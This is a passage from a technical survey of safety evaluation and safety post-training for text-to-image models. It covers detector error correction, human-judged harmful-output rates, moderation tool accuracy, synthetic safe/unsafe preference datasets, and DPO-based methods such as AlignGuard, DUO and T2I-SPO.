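Neither score is easy to compare across papers. FID tends to be higher for smaller samples. Liu and colleagues measured an FID of 70 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,000 captions, while Schramowski and colleagues measured 14.4 for version 1.4 on 30,000, and the difference in sample size probably explains most of the gap. The scores can also differ from human judgments. At its strongest setting, Schramowski and colleagues' steering raised the FID from 14.4 to 18.8, yet 64% of the judgments in their user study rated its images as equal to or better than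 the originals.

### How detector errors distort the rate

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and both change the measured rate. Let p be the true share of unsafe images, r the detector's recall and f its false positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share r of the unsafe images and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, so the measured rate m is

m = r·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose 5% of a model's images are unsafe, and the detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The detector flags 0.80 × 5% = 4% of all images correctly and 0.05 × 95% = 4.75% wrongly. The measured rate of unsafe images is therefore 8.75%, and more than half of the flagged images are harmless.

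| True unsafe rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

Apart from chance variation, no model can score below 5% with this detector, even if it never produces an unsafe image. The detector overstates the rate of unsafe images for fairly safe models and understates it for very unsafe ones. It also understates progress, since halving the true rate from 10% to 5% lowers the measured rate by only 30%.

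Anyone who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) recovers the 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. Finding r and f is difficult because people must label a sample of images from the same model and the same kind of prompt.

Published results give some indication of the real floor for NudeNet and Q16. Liu and colleagues reported an IP of 0.06 for 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. If all the resulting pictures were harmless, the false positive rate was 6%, close to the 5% in the example. The comparison is rough, because the 5% is invented and some of the flagged pictures may really have been unsafe. Everyday scenes of kitchens and buses probably also cause fewer false alarms than the darker scenes that I2P prompts often describe.

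Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false positive rate on I2P from the share of pictures still flagged at their strongest setting, roughly 9% overall and between 6% and 14% by category. They assumed that most of those pictures were harmless. By that estimate, AlignGuard's 11% on I2P would be mostly false alarms. But the false positive rate cannot be 9% for every model, because Poppi and colleagues used the same pair of detectors on I2P and measured 3.5% and 3.9% for two newer methods. The number of false alarms depends on what a model generates. A method that replaces gloomy scenes with bland ones also removes many harmless pictures that Q16 would have flagged, which improves its score without making anyone safer.

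### Five open models, judged by people

In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos used human judges. They had a language model turn captions of real news photographs into harmful prompts in five categories. They tested SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned and marketed as able to produce explicit content, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL. They switched off all external filters, so the results apply to the models alone, not to services built on them.

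Eight annotators rated 1,500 images, with at least four ratings per image. The set had 250 images for each harmful category and 250 from the original captions, with about 50 per group from each model. The annotators used a four-point scale of safe, mild, moderate and extreme. In the main results, a rating of mild or above counts as unsafe.

| Prompt category | Mild or worse | Moderate or extreme | Lowest model | Highest model |
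|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% | 85.2% | SDXL, 74% | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 98% |
| Sexual | 47.6% | 38.4% | SDXL, 32% | FLUX.1-dev, 66% |
| Hate | 46.0% | 27.6% | SDXL, 28% | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 70% |
| Stereotypes | 43.6% | 32.0% | SDXL, 34% | Stable Diffusion 3.5, 66% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% | 22.9% | AbsoluteReality, 4% | FLUX.1-dev, 60% |

The last two columns use the "mild or worse" threshold. With the original news captions, at least 96.8% of the images were safe in every category, so the harmful prompts caused the difference. The choice of threshold matters most for hate, where counting only moderate and extreme images lowers the rate from 46.0% to 27.6%.

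SDXL's rates may be low because it is worse at drawing what a harmful prompt describes, rather than because it is safer by design. It also had the lowest automatic scores for picture quality and prompt-following. The self-harm figures understate how much harmful content those prompts produced. The annotators found violence in 71.9% of the images from self-harm prompts, about twice the share in which they recognised self-harm.

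The eight annotators agreed closely on sexual content and violence, at about 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and less on hate and stereotypes, at about 0.6. Agreement was only 0.24 in the Google study, which used disputed pictures and a diverse group of raters. All eight annotators had a Greek cultural background, so their judgments, especially about stereotypes, might not match those of the people depicted.

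Giakoumoglou and colleagues then ran Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's Moderation API and Amazon's Rekognition on the same images and compared the results with the human verdicts. Each cell below gives recall, then precision (the share of flagged images that people also considered unsafe).

| Category | ShieldGemma | OpenAI Moderation | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 20% / 10% | 30% / 98% | 71% / 65% |
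| Violence | 37% / 59% | 69% / 93% | 63% / 94% |
| Self-harm | 59% / 9% | 15% / 93% | 65% / 18% |
| Hate | 56% / 22% | 4% / 4% | 7% / 100% |
| Stereotypes | 32% / 10% | 8% / 5% | 0% / 0% |

OpenAI's tool and Rekognition did reasonably well on violence, but all three tools did badly on hate and stereotypes, partly because ShieldGemma and OpenAI's tool have no category for either when judging images. For those two tools, the team had to use the highest score in any other category.

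Some of the low recall comes from the threshold. The team counted an image as flagged only if the tool's score exceeded 0.5. At that threshold, OpenAI's tool caught only 15% of the self-harm images. But it scored a random unsafe image higher than a random safe one about 95% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch many more. For stereotypes, the corresponding figures are between 46% and 49%, no better than chance, so no threshold would help.

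The assessment also shows how an automatic judge can mislead a comparison between models. On the full set of images from sexual prompts, OpenAI's tool flagged 45.8% for AbsoluteReality and 10.4% for FLUX.1-dev. The human annotators found 54% unsafe for AbsoluteReality and 66% for FLUX.1-dev. The tool has almost no false positives, so one could try to correct its rates by dividing them by its average recall of 0.304, but this gives about 34% for FLUX.1-dev and an impossible 151% or so for AbsoluteReality. The tool evidently catches a much larger share of AbsoluteReality's unsafe images, perhaps because they are more explicit. A correction therefore needs a separate recall for each model.

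### What the tests miss

**Shared detectors.** Some methods are scored by the same detectors that shaped their training data. Poppi and colleagues labeled their training images with NudeNet and Q16, then measured the result with the same two detectors. The model may learn to avoid whatever these detectors flag, including their mistakes. Those mistakes are common, since people agreed with only 81% of the image labels in a sample of 1,000 pairs.

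To address this problem, the team re-evaluated the images with LlavaGuard, which was not used in training. On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ShieldCLIP reduced the unsafe share from 38.1% to 3.5% according to the original detectors and from 24.8% to 1.8% according to LlavaGuard. In 1,200 side-by-side comparisons, 20 human annotators also clearly preferred its images for safety over those of three rival methods. The improvement is therefore probably real, but papers that use the same detectors for training and evaluation provide no such assurance.

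Test prompts do not resemble ordinary use. OpenAI cautions that it designed its prompts to produce violations and that the results do not show how often violations occur in real traffic. If 40% of the images from such prompts are unsafe but only one request in 1,000 resembles them, the unsafe images from these requests make up 0.04% of all images, which is still 400,000 in every billion. Only the provider can measure the share of such requests, so outsiders can compare models but cannot estimate how much harm a service causes.

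*InGuard* points out that most prompt sets also contain only risky prompts, so they cannot show whether a model mishandles harmless but borderline requests. They measure how often prompts lead to harm but not how severe the harm is, so a model that produces a few extreme images can score better than one that produces many mild ones.

**Small samples.** A test with thousands of images can still have very few per category. With 50 images, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. In the October 2026 assessment, 36% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from sexual prompts were unsafe, compared with 32% of SDXL's, a difference of two images. Finding no unsafe images in 50 attempts is also weak evidence of safety, because a model with a true rate of nearly 6% would still have about a 5% chance of that result.

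Generating more images per prompt helps less than it seems to, because images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. OpenAI faced this problem with the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0. The mode produced so few violating images that the company reran the same prompts to get enough to measure its filters.

**CSAM.** Testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material can itself be illegal. In Britain, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-made image that looks like a photograph, so a tester who asked a model for such an image and received one could be committing a crime. The public prompt sets described here do not measure this risk, and a low IP on I2P is no evidence that a model cannot produce CSAM.

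Researchers work around the ban by testing stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in the experiment by Creţu and colleagues, but these tests cannot show how a model responds to the forbidden request. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors, but its April 2026 system card does not report those results separately.

In November 2025, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would create an exception for authorised testers. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate CSAM. The proposal also covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. Testers could then measure a model's harmful output directly before its release, when the developer can still change the weights.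 The exception would not protect testers without authorisation or those working under another country's law.

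## Building training pairs of safe and unsafe images

Safety post-training with preference pairs requires thousands of unsafe images, each matched with a safe alternative. Liu and colleagues knew of no suitable dataset when they developed AlignGuard, so they used a language model and an image generator to make one automatically, which they called CoProV2. This approach can produce pairs cheaply, but the resulting data can have flaws.

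### From a concept to a pair of pictures

The process starts with a list of 723 harmful concepts, such as "fight" and "weapon", in the seven categories that most research uses. A language model produced the list, which first appeared in CoPro, a collection of prompts made for the prompt filter *Latent Guard* (2024).

Next, the language model Mistral-Nemo-Instruct writes captions of up to 15 words, each describing a scene around one concept. Its instructions require each caption to include the exact word for the concept and, if that word has several meanings, to use the harmful one. For "gun", a caption about a cowboy aiming at a cow is a good answer, but one about children playing with toy guns is not. The older CoPro prompts often led to harmless images. Detectors flagged 23% of the images from those prompts, compared with 43% for CoProV2.

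The language model then rewrites each caption to remove the concept. A caption about two men fighting in a street might become one about two men talking in the same street. Finally, the generator that the developer wants to make safer draws a picture from each caption.

The result is 23,690 pairs, or about 33 per concept. Liu and colleagues used 15,690 for training and kept 8,000 for testing. During training, they treated the safe image as the preferred one for both captions, so each pair provided two training examples. That probably explains why the versions they released as Visualignment for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL have about 31,400 rows each.

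Liu and colleagues say that the rewriting changes the meaning as little as possible, but they instruct the language model to write a "very positive statement", which may say the opposite of the original. The street fight could therefore become a sunny street party, with different light, crowd and mood. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) has a similar problem. Its instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro require each safe prompt to be close in meaning to the unsafe one, but the example they give pairs a person jogging in a park with a violent street fight.

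Liu and colleagues also don't describe checking whether the "unsafe" pictures are actually unsafe. Detectors flagged only 51% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the unsafe test prompts. The true share may be higher, because the detectors miss some kinds of harm, but many of the rejected training pictures are probably harmless. Each harmless picture that is rejected trains the model to avoid something it should be able to generate, such as a dark street where nobody is fighting.

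### Which picture to prefer

An image generator always produces an image, so it can't refuse a request in words as a chatbot can, and its developer has to decide what it should draw when someone asks for a harmful image, such as a fight. In Sage, a dataset by Lei and colleagues, the choice depends on the user. Liu and colleagues compared three options on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Preferred picture for an unsafe prompt | IP | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
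|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe picture with a warning sign on top | 0.16 | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Paired safe picture | 0.07 | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The paired safe picture worked best for safety by a wide margin. Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, explain why a close match helps. If a developer trains a model to avoid a picture of a naked woman in a forest, the model may also get worse at drawing women and forests, because nothing in the picture identifies nudity as the problem. If the preferred picture shows the same woman dressed, in the same forest, the training signal comes almost entirely from the nudity.

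A black image differs from the street fight in every respect, so training also pushes the model away from streets and people. The FID supports this explanation, since training with black images also worsened the pictures from harmless captions. Training with the warning sign did not, and it even scored slightly better on quality than training with the paired picture. Its safety result was weaker, probably because the preferred picture still contains whatever the sign doesn't cover, so training does less to stop the model from drawing it.

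### How many pairs are enough

Liu and colleagues also retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on random parts of CoProV2.

| Share of the training data | IP | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 27.3 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 27.2 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 32.3 |

The results don't support their conclusion that performance falls as the dataset shrinks and that larger datasets are therefore worth building. The full dataset gave the best result, but the model trained on about 1,570 pairs was safer than the one trained on five times as many. CLIPScore is flat across the three smaller sets and then rises by five points. If more data helped steadily, both measures should improve steadily. Differences between training runs or in the set-up could produce this pattern, and only repeated runs at each size would show whether they did. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the comparison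 of preferred pictures.

Park and colleagues found that a narrow task needs very few pairs. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 not to generate nudity, varying the number of pairs from 1 to 1,024. The model's resistance to attacks improved up to about 64 pairs and hardly at all after that. At 64 pairs for each of 723 concepts, a developer would need about 46,000 pairs, twice as many as CoProV2 contains. The number needed is probably lower because many of the concepts overlap.

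### Other ways to make and label pairs

Park and colleagues first tried swapping the unsafe word in a prompt for a safe one, much as CoProV2 does, but the two pictures often differed in unrelated ways. They therefore edit the unsafe picture using SDEdit. They add enough noise to hide the details but keep the rough layout (75% of the way to pure noise), then have the model remove the noise while steering it away from nudity and towards clothing.

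Park and colleagues made 256 pairs of safe and unsafe images for nudity. They checked the pairs with the NudeNet detector and replaced any in which the unsafe image showed no nudity or the safe one still did. For violence, they made 64 pairs for each of four themes: blood, suffering, guns and horror. The safe counterpart of a bleeding man was a man "in comfort", which is a much vaguer opposite than a dressed person is of a naked one. Training on violence was also less stable, although they attribute this to violence being more abstract and varied.

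Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* that pairs made by editing prompts link safety with poor quality. If the safe image is also uglier or ignores most of the request, the model learns those flaws too. Their dataset, LibraAlign-100K, therefore labels both safety and quality.

The larger of the dataset's two parts contains about 90,000 pairs of images. To build it, Ruan and colleagues took harmful prompts from I2P and another collection of real users' prompts, and generated images from them with several models. GPT-4o decided which image in each pair was more harmful, even when both had the same severity rating on a four-level scale. The researchers used these judgments to train a smaller model that gives any image a harm score.

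The second part has 10,760 pairs for training the generator. In 8,265 of them, SDXL redrew a harmful image according to a safe prompt, keeping much of the background and style. The other 2,495 pair two safe images of different quality. Every image has a harm score and a quality score, and the preferred image is the one with the higher value of

quality − 0.15 × harm

This rule can favour the more harmful image. For example, a safe image with a quality of 19 and a harm score of −4 gets a combined score of 19.6, while a harmful one with 20 and 2 gets 19.7 (these numbers are invented, on roughly the scales that the paper uses). Ruan and colleagues want to allow this in some cases because they don't want a model to ruin a classical nude painting for the sake of safety, but the rule could also favour a well-drawn picture of an assault.

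On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ruan and colleagues' model produced flagged images for 4.4% of the sexual I2P prompts, compared with 10.5% for AlignGuard. Across all seven categories, AlignGuard did better, at 13.2% compared with 17.1%. Their model scored higher on several measures of quality for harmless prompts. Ruan and colleagues also changed the training method, so the results can't be attributed to the data alone. The I2P results may also overstate the model's safety, because some of its training prompts came from I2P.

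*DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) used about 25,000 hateful posts about race, gender or disability, taken from existing collections, as prompts for SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney. It generated ten images for each post and paired hateful images with non-hateful ones, which gave about 100,000 pairs without any rewriting or editing. Language models that can read images labelled the results, and their agreement with human annotators was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

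Both images in a DETONATE pair come from the same prompt, but they can differ in composition, style and other details that vary by chance. The posts used as prompts are insults rather than descriptions of pictures, so they may not resemble what someone would type to get a hateful image. Prasad and colleagues found the posts by searching for slurs and similar keywords, and kept only images that a viewer could recognize as hateful without seeing the prompt. These choices leave out most coded language and many stereotypes, which were the hard cases in the *TIDIER* tests.

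| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the safe image | Who labels the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 | 23,690 | New image from a rewritten prompt | Nobody; the prompt decides |
| Park and colleagues, nudity | 256 | Unsafe image, partly redrawn | NudeNet |
| LibraAlign, training part | 10,760 | Mostly harmful images, redrawn | Two scoring models, for harm and quality |
| DETONATE | About 100,000 | Another image from the same prompt | Language models, with human checks |

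Some newer methods don't use pairs. *GuardPaint* (2026) argues that paired images require either human labelling or an expensive model, and instead trains on single images marked safe or unsafe. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from just 1,400 unsafe prompts and 1,400 harmless captions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own images and learns from their scores. Both methods make data collection easier, but they lose the direct contrast that shows a model which part of an image to change.

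### When preference data makes a model less safe

Most preference data is unrelated to safety. Pick-a-Pic v2, a popular collection, contains about 850,000 pairs in which people chose the image they liked better for a prompt. Some prompts are sexual or violent, and for those, people may well have preferred the image that best shows the requested content. Training on such a pair rewards the model for generating harmful images.

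Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested the effect with three prompts that did not ask for sexual content: "a woman standing", "a beautiful woman" and "a hot girl". They generated 200 images per prompt from each version of the model, and three of the researchers labelled every image as harmful or not. For each prompt, the model trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 produced a share of harmful images at least 30% higher than the original model's.

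The team then selected 5,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, favouring pairs with a clear difference in quality, varied prompts, and prompts that GPT-3.5 rated as well written and free of harmful content. A model trained on this subset produced fewer harmful images than the original model. It also trained for far fewer steps, which could explain a smaller increase in harm but not a drop below the original model's level. Human raters preferred its images overall to those of the model trained on all the data, by 54.8% to 37.0%, so the filtering did not reduce quality.

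Three prompts about women can't show how much harm the full dataset adds in general, and the researchers who labelled the images also designed the filter. The result is still a good reason to screen preference data before using it, even when the goal is only to make images more attractive. LibraAlign may have a related problem because its quality scores come from PickScore, a model trained on Pick-a-Pic. If Pick-a-Pic users preferred images that closely followed their sexual prompts, PickScore may give some harmful images high scores.

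### What synthetic pairs miss

The captions in CoProV2 always name the harmful concept, but real requests often don't, as with the many innocent-looking prompts in I2P. The pairs also contain few cases where a suspicious object is harmless. The language model that rewrites the captions has to remove the harmful concept without using a synonym, so if the concept in a caption about a knife attack is "knife", the safe image shouldn't contain a knife. An image model trained on these pairs may therefore learn to avoid generating knives rather than attacks.

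Pairs made by editing can have the same gap. Park and colleagues warn that removing a concept may affect harmless things that look very similar. After removing violence, they checked how the model drew ketchup and strawberry jam. They suggest adding lookalikes to the training pairs. For the street fight, these could be a boxing match or two friends wrestling, with the harmless picture preferred.

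A generator can't supply a good example of something it draws badly. If Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a fight into tangled limbs, the rejected, unsafe image mostly shows that model's drawing errors. A newer model may draw the fight convincingly and so need new pairs.

None of these four datasets pairs an uploaded photograph with an instruction to alter it, so they can't teach a model when an edit to a real person's picture becomes abusive.

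Developers cannot use the usual method for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because creating the rejected image would be a crime in countries such as Britain. They can train on separate pairs for adult nudity and for ordinary images of children, but neither kind of pair contains the combination that the model must never generate.

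## Preference optimization for safety

Direct preference optimization (DPO), first used to train language models, turns preference pairs into a training loss. AlignGuard (Liu et al.) adapted it to image safety, and several other methods start from the same formula.

### From a preference to a loss

Suppose every picture x had a score r(x) for how desirable it is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, then gives the chance that the safe picture x⁺ beats the unsafe picture x⁻:

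chance = σ(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2.5 gives about 92%.

A developer could train one model to predict these scores and then train the generator to earn high ones, with a penalty of strength β for drifting away from the original generator. Park and colleagues write out the solution to that problem. The ideal generator multiplies the original probability of each picture by exp(r(x)/β), then rescales so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the score in terms of the two generators:

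r(x) = β log(q(x) / q_ref(x)) + constant

Here q(x) is the probability that the trained model generates x, and q_ref(x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model generates x. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so training needs the two generators but no separate scoring model.

Nobody can compute q(x) exactly for a diffusion model, because that would mean adding up every possible path from noise to the finished picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the denoising error instead. Roughly speaking, a model estimates the added noise more accurately for pictures that it is likely to generate. Training therefore adds noise to both pictures, has both models estimate it, and compares their errors:

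d⁺ = ‖ε − ε̂(x⁺ₜ, p)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_ref(x⁺ₜ, p)‖²

d⁻ = ‖ε − ε̂(x⁻ₜ, p)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_ref(x⁻ₜ, p)‖²

L = −log σ(β(d⁻ − d⁺))

As before, ε is the added noise, p is the prompt, and ε̂ and ε̂_ref are the noise estimates of the trained model and the frozen copy. A negative d⁺ means that the trained model now estimates the noise in the safe picture better than the copy does, and a positive d⁻ means that it does worse on the unsafe one. The loss depends only on the margin d⁻ − d⁺. Each training step uses one random noise level, and some versions, such as Lei and colleagues', give certain noise levels more weight.

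Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training then lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.02 and raises the error on the unsafe one by 0.03. The margin becomes 0.05, and with β = 50, the loss falls to −log σ(2.5), or 0.079.

The weight β also determines how soon a pair's influence on training fades. The size of each update is proportional to σ(−β × margin), which falls from 0.5 to 0.076 in this example. With β = 500, the same fall would happen at a margin of only 0.005, so the model would stay closer to the original. Park and colleagues tried values from 100 to 2,000 and found that lower values removed more nudity but also changed harmless pictures more, which is consistent with the formula.

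*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) removes the frozen copy, which takes up memory. It reports that an SDXL model trained this way won most safety comparisons with other methods but does not screen out every unsafe image.

### Why a lower loss can come with worse pictures

The loss rewards a wide margin, however the model achieves it.

| Situation | Change in error, safe picture | Change in error, unsafe picture | Margin | Loss (β = 50) |
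|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better at the safe picture | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.079 |
| Worse at both pictures | +0.03 | +0.08 | 0.05 | 0.079 |

In the last row, the model has become worse at generating the preferred image. A developer who watched only the loss could not tell this case from the one in the row above.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on general image preferences. The margin between the model's errors on preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and image quality could deteriorate as training went on.

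This happens because the model uses the same weights to generate both pictures, so an update that makes it worse at the rejected picture can also make it worse at the preferred one. Safety pairs may be especially prone to this because a good pair shows the same street or person twice. Most of what the model needs to generate the unsafe picture is also needed for the safe one.

Fu and colleagues limit how hard each update pushes against the rejected picture. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients, the directions in which the errors on the preferred and rejected pictures rise fastest. If the update gives the rejected picture a weight λ, a small step of size η changes the preferred picture's error by about

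−η(‖g⁺‖² − λ g⁺·g⁻)

Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 1 and the overlap g⁺·g⁻ is 2. At full weight (λ = 1), the preferred picture's error rises by η. At λ = 0.5 it stays the same, and anything lower reduces it. The method calculates this limit at every step and keeps λ slightly below it. If the overlap is zero or negative, the preferred picture needs no protection. To save computation, the method uses gradients with respect to the model's output instead of its weights, so the protection is approximate. Fu and colleagues found that it improved picture quality over ordinary DPO, but they did not test it for safety. The safety methods mostly protect quality in other ways.

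### AlignGuard

Liu and colleagues apply the DPO loss to both captions of each CoProV2 pair, such as the captions about two men fighting and talking in a street, and add the results:

L_align = L_DPO(safe picture preferred, unsafe picture rejected, unsafe caption)

L_con = L_DPO(safe picture preferred, unsafe picture rejected, safe caption)

L = L_align + L_con

The alignment loss, L_align, trains the model to draw the men talking when the caption asks for a fight. Used alone, this loss would train the model not to follow captions, and the effect could spread to harmless ones. The consistency loss, L_con, pairs the safe picture with the caption that matches it, so the model is also trained to follow captions.

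When Liu and colleagues left out the consistency loss, image quality fell as expected, with FID rising from 71.0 to 74.8 and CLIPScore falling from 32.3 to 30.8. The inappropriate probability (IP) also rose, from 0.07 to 0.16, which the expected drop in quality doesn't explain. Perhaps the consistency loss lowers IP by adding a second training signal that pushes the model away from every unsafe picture.

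Liu and colleagues noticed that performance fell as they added more concepts to one training run. They suspected that the scenes had become too varied for one LoRA to learn, so they trained seven LoRAs, which they call experts, one for each category of harm. Training an expert on one GPU takes about two hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 18 hours for SDXL.

Loading all seven experts at once can make them interfere with each other, and running them separately multiplies the computation needed for each image. Co-Merge combines them into one LoRA of the same size. The experts share one architecture, so every neuron in one has a counterpart in each of the other six.

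1. Take 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly across the categories.
2. Load one expert at a time, run every prompt, and record how strongly each neuron responds, ignoring the sign.
3. For each prompt and each neuron position, give a point to the expert with the strongest response.
4. Fill each position in the merged LoRA with the neuron from the expert that has the most points there.

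Suppose that for one neuron, the violence expert has the strongest response on 45 prompts, the sexual-content expert on 30, and the other experts on a combined 25. The merged LoRA takes that neuron from the violence expert and discards the other six versions.

The merged LoRA had an IP of 0.07 on the CoProV2 test prompts. Liu and colleagues report an average of 0.16 for a single LoRA trained on all the data, but that figure must be a mistake, because the seven category results beside it range from 0.16 to 0.22 and have a mean of about 0.20. The benefit of merging is therefore larger than the paper reports.

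Specialisation may not explain this, though. In five of the seven categories, at least one other expert did better than the category's own. For sexual prompts, the hate expert reduced the IP to 0.11, while the sexual-content expert reduced it to 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. But if the experts overlap this much, merging seven LoRAs trained on random mixtures of the data might work just as well, and the paper doesn't report this simple experiment.

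The merging method also matters. Averaging the seven experts' weights gave an IP of 0.14, with slightly better quality scores than Co-Merge. TIES, a more elaborate method, reached an IP of 0.09 but raised the FID to 79.8. Co-Merge also works with only 10 prompts instead of 100, with an IP of 0.08 and a CLIPScore one point higher.

**Results on its own test set.** Liu and colleagues trained three models. The table gives each model's IP on the held-out CoProV2 prompts and its quality scores on harmless captions.

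| Model | IP before → after | FID before → after (lower is better) | CLIPScore before → after (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 69.8 → 71.0 | 33.5 → 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 → 0.12 | 70.5 → 72.0 | 35.0 → 34.1 |
| SDXL | 0.49 → 0.09 | 68.9 → 75.2 | 35.6 → 34.7 |

The improvement is large in all three cases. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detectors still flag 0.07, close to the 0.06 they flag for everyday captions, so many of these remaining cases could be false alarms. That model's pictures also varied about as much as before.

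The next best result on Stable Diffusion 1.5 came from ESD-u, a concept erasure method, with an IP of 0.22. This comparison somewhat favours AlignGuard, because it trained on thousands of pairs while ESD-u received only the names of the seven categories. Liu and colleagues limited ESD-u to the category names because it broke down when given all 723 concepts. Its IP fell to 0.10, but its FID rose to 117. The fairer conclusion is that AlignGuard can handle hundreds of concepts without ruining the model, which the erasure methods tested could not.

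Developers can also trade image quality for more safety. Doubling the rank of each LoRA from 4 to 8 reduced the IP to 0.03 but raised the FID to 73.4. Doubling it again to 16 left the IP unchanged and raised the FID to 77.7. AlignGuard also reduced unsafe images from unfamiliar and adversarial prompts, which are a harder test than prompts written like its training data.

### Changing the pictures, the labels or the loss

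Four other methods start from the same DPO loss: DUO (Park et al.); T2I-SPO, earlier called SC-DPO (Ruan et al.); SafetyBPO (Wu, Zhu and Zhang, CVPR Findings 2026); and DPO-Kernels, published with the DETONATE dataset (Prasad et al.).

| Method | Starting model | Main safety result |
|---|---|---|
| DUO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nearly 90% of adversarial prompts for nudity failed |
| T2I-SPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | IP on sexual I2P prompts fell from 31.9% to 4.4% |
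| SafetyBPO | Probably Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 | IP on I2P fell from 0.38 to 0.11 |
| DPO-Kernels | SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Toxicity score fell from 0.31 to 0.12 and from 0.28 to 0.11 |

These results come from different tests, so the table cannot rank the methods.

**DUO** aims to remove a model's ability to draw nudity, whatever words the prompt uses. Many earlier methods change how a model responds to certain words, but Park and colleagues argue that this misses too many synonyms and indirect phrases. They therefore train on closely matched pictures and do not change the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model.

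In early experiments, the penalty built into DPO did not preserve the model's other abilities well enough. Park and colleagues added a second penalty:

L_prior = ‖ε̂_ref(x_T) − ε̂(x_T)‖²

Here x_T is the pure noise from which generation starts. The penalty keeps the trained model's first estimate close to the original model's. It applies only at this point because pure noise contains no trace of an unsafe picture, so the penalty doesn't preserve what training is supposed to remove. Without the penalty, everyday captions produced unrecognisable pictures at low values of β.

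With the penalty, removing nudity barely affected quality. At β = 250, the FID rose from 13.52 to 13.59 and the CLIPScore fell from 30.95 to 30.84. Violence was harder to remove. At β = 1,000, the FID was no worse than the original model's, but at β = 500 it was 18.3, and the attacks still succeeded more often than for nudity.

**T2I-SPO** keeps the DPO loss but changes which picture counts as preferred. As in the LibraAlign data, it prefers the picture with the higher value of quality minus 0.15 times harm. A larger multiplier makes the labels depend almost entirely on safety, which turns the method into ordinary safety DPO. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, pictures then matched harmless prompts less well.

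The method also trains more on difficult pairs. It tracks each pair's recent loss, and if a pair improves at less than a fifth of the average rate, the method adds an altered copy of it, for example with sharper edges or shifted colours, to the current batch. It picks whichever of several possible alterations changes the gradient most.

T2I-SPO's advantage is mainly in quality. On sexual prompts, its IP of 4.4% was nearly the same as the 4.7% for RECE, a concept-erasure method. But on harmless prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a model trained to predict human preferences gave T2I-SPO an average score of 0.28, compared with 0.07 for RECE, −0.11 for AlignGuard and 0.16 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. T2I-SPO probably scored higher than the original because it also learned from pairs in which both pictures are safe and one is better drawn. The other methods had no such pairs, so part of the gain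 may have little to do with safety.

**SafetyBPO** combines training towards safe images with training on what to avoid. Its code builds on Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-NPO. Diffusion-NPO trains a model to favour the worse images, then steers generation away from that model's estimates. SafetyBPO's training on what to avoid probably works in a similar way. It has one part for images and one for prompts.

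In an ablation in the supplement to *SafetyBPO*, training towards safe pictures alone reduced the IP on I2P from 0.38 to 0.26. Adding one of the method's two avoiding parts reduced it to 0.21 or 0.17, depending on which, and adding both reduced it to 0.11. Training towards safe prompts, without a safe picture to aim for, distorted the images so badly that the final method leaves it out. This result supports giving the model a good picture to move towards.

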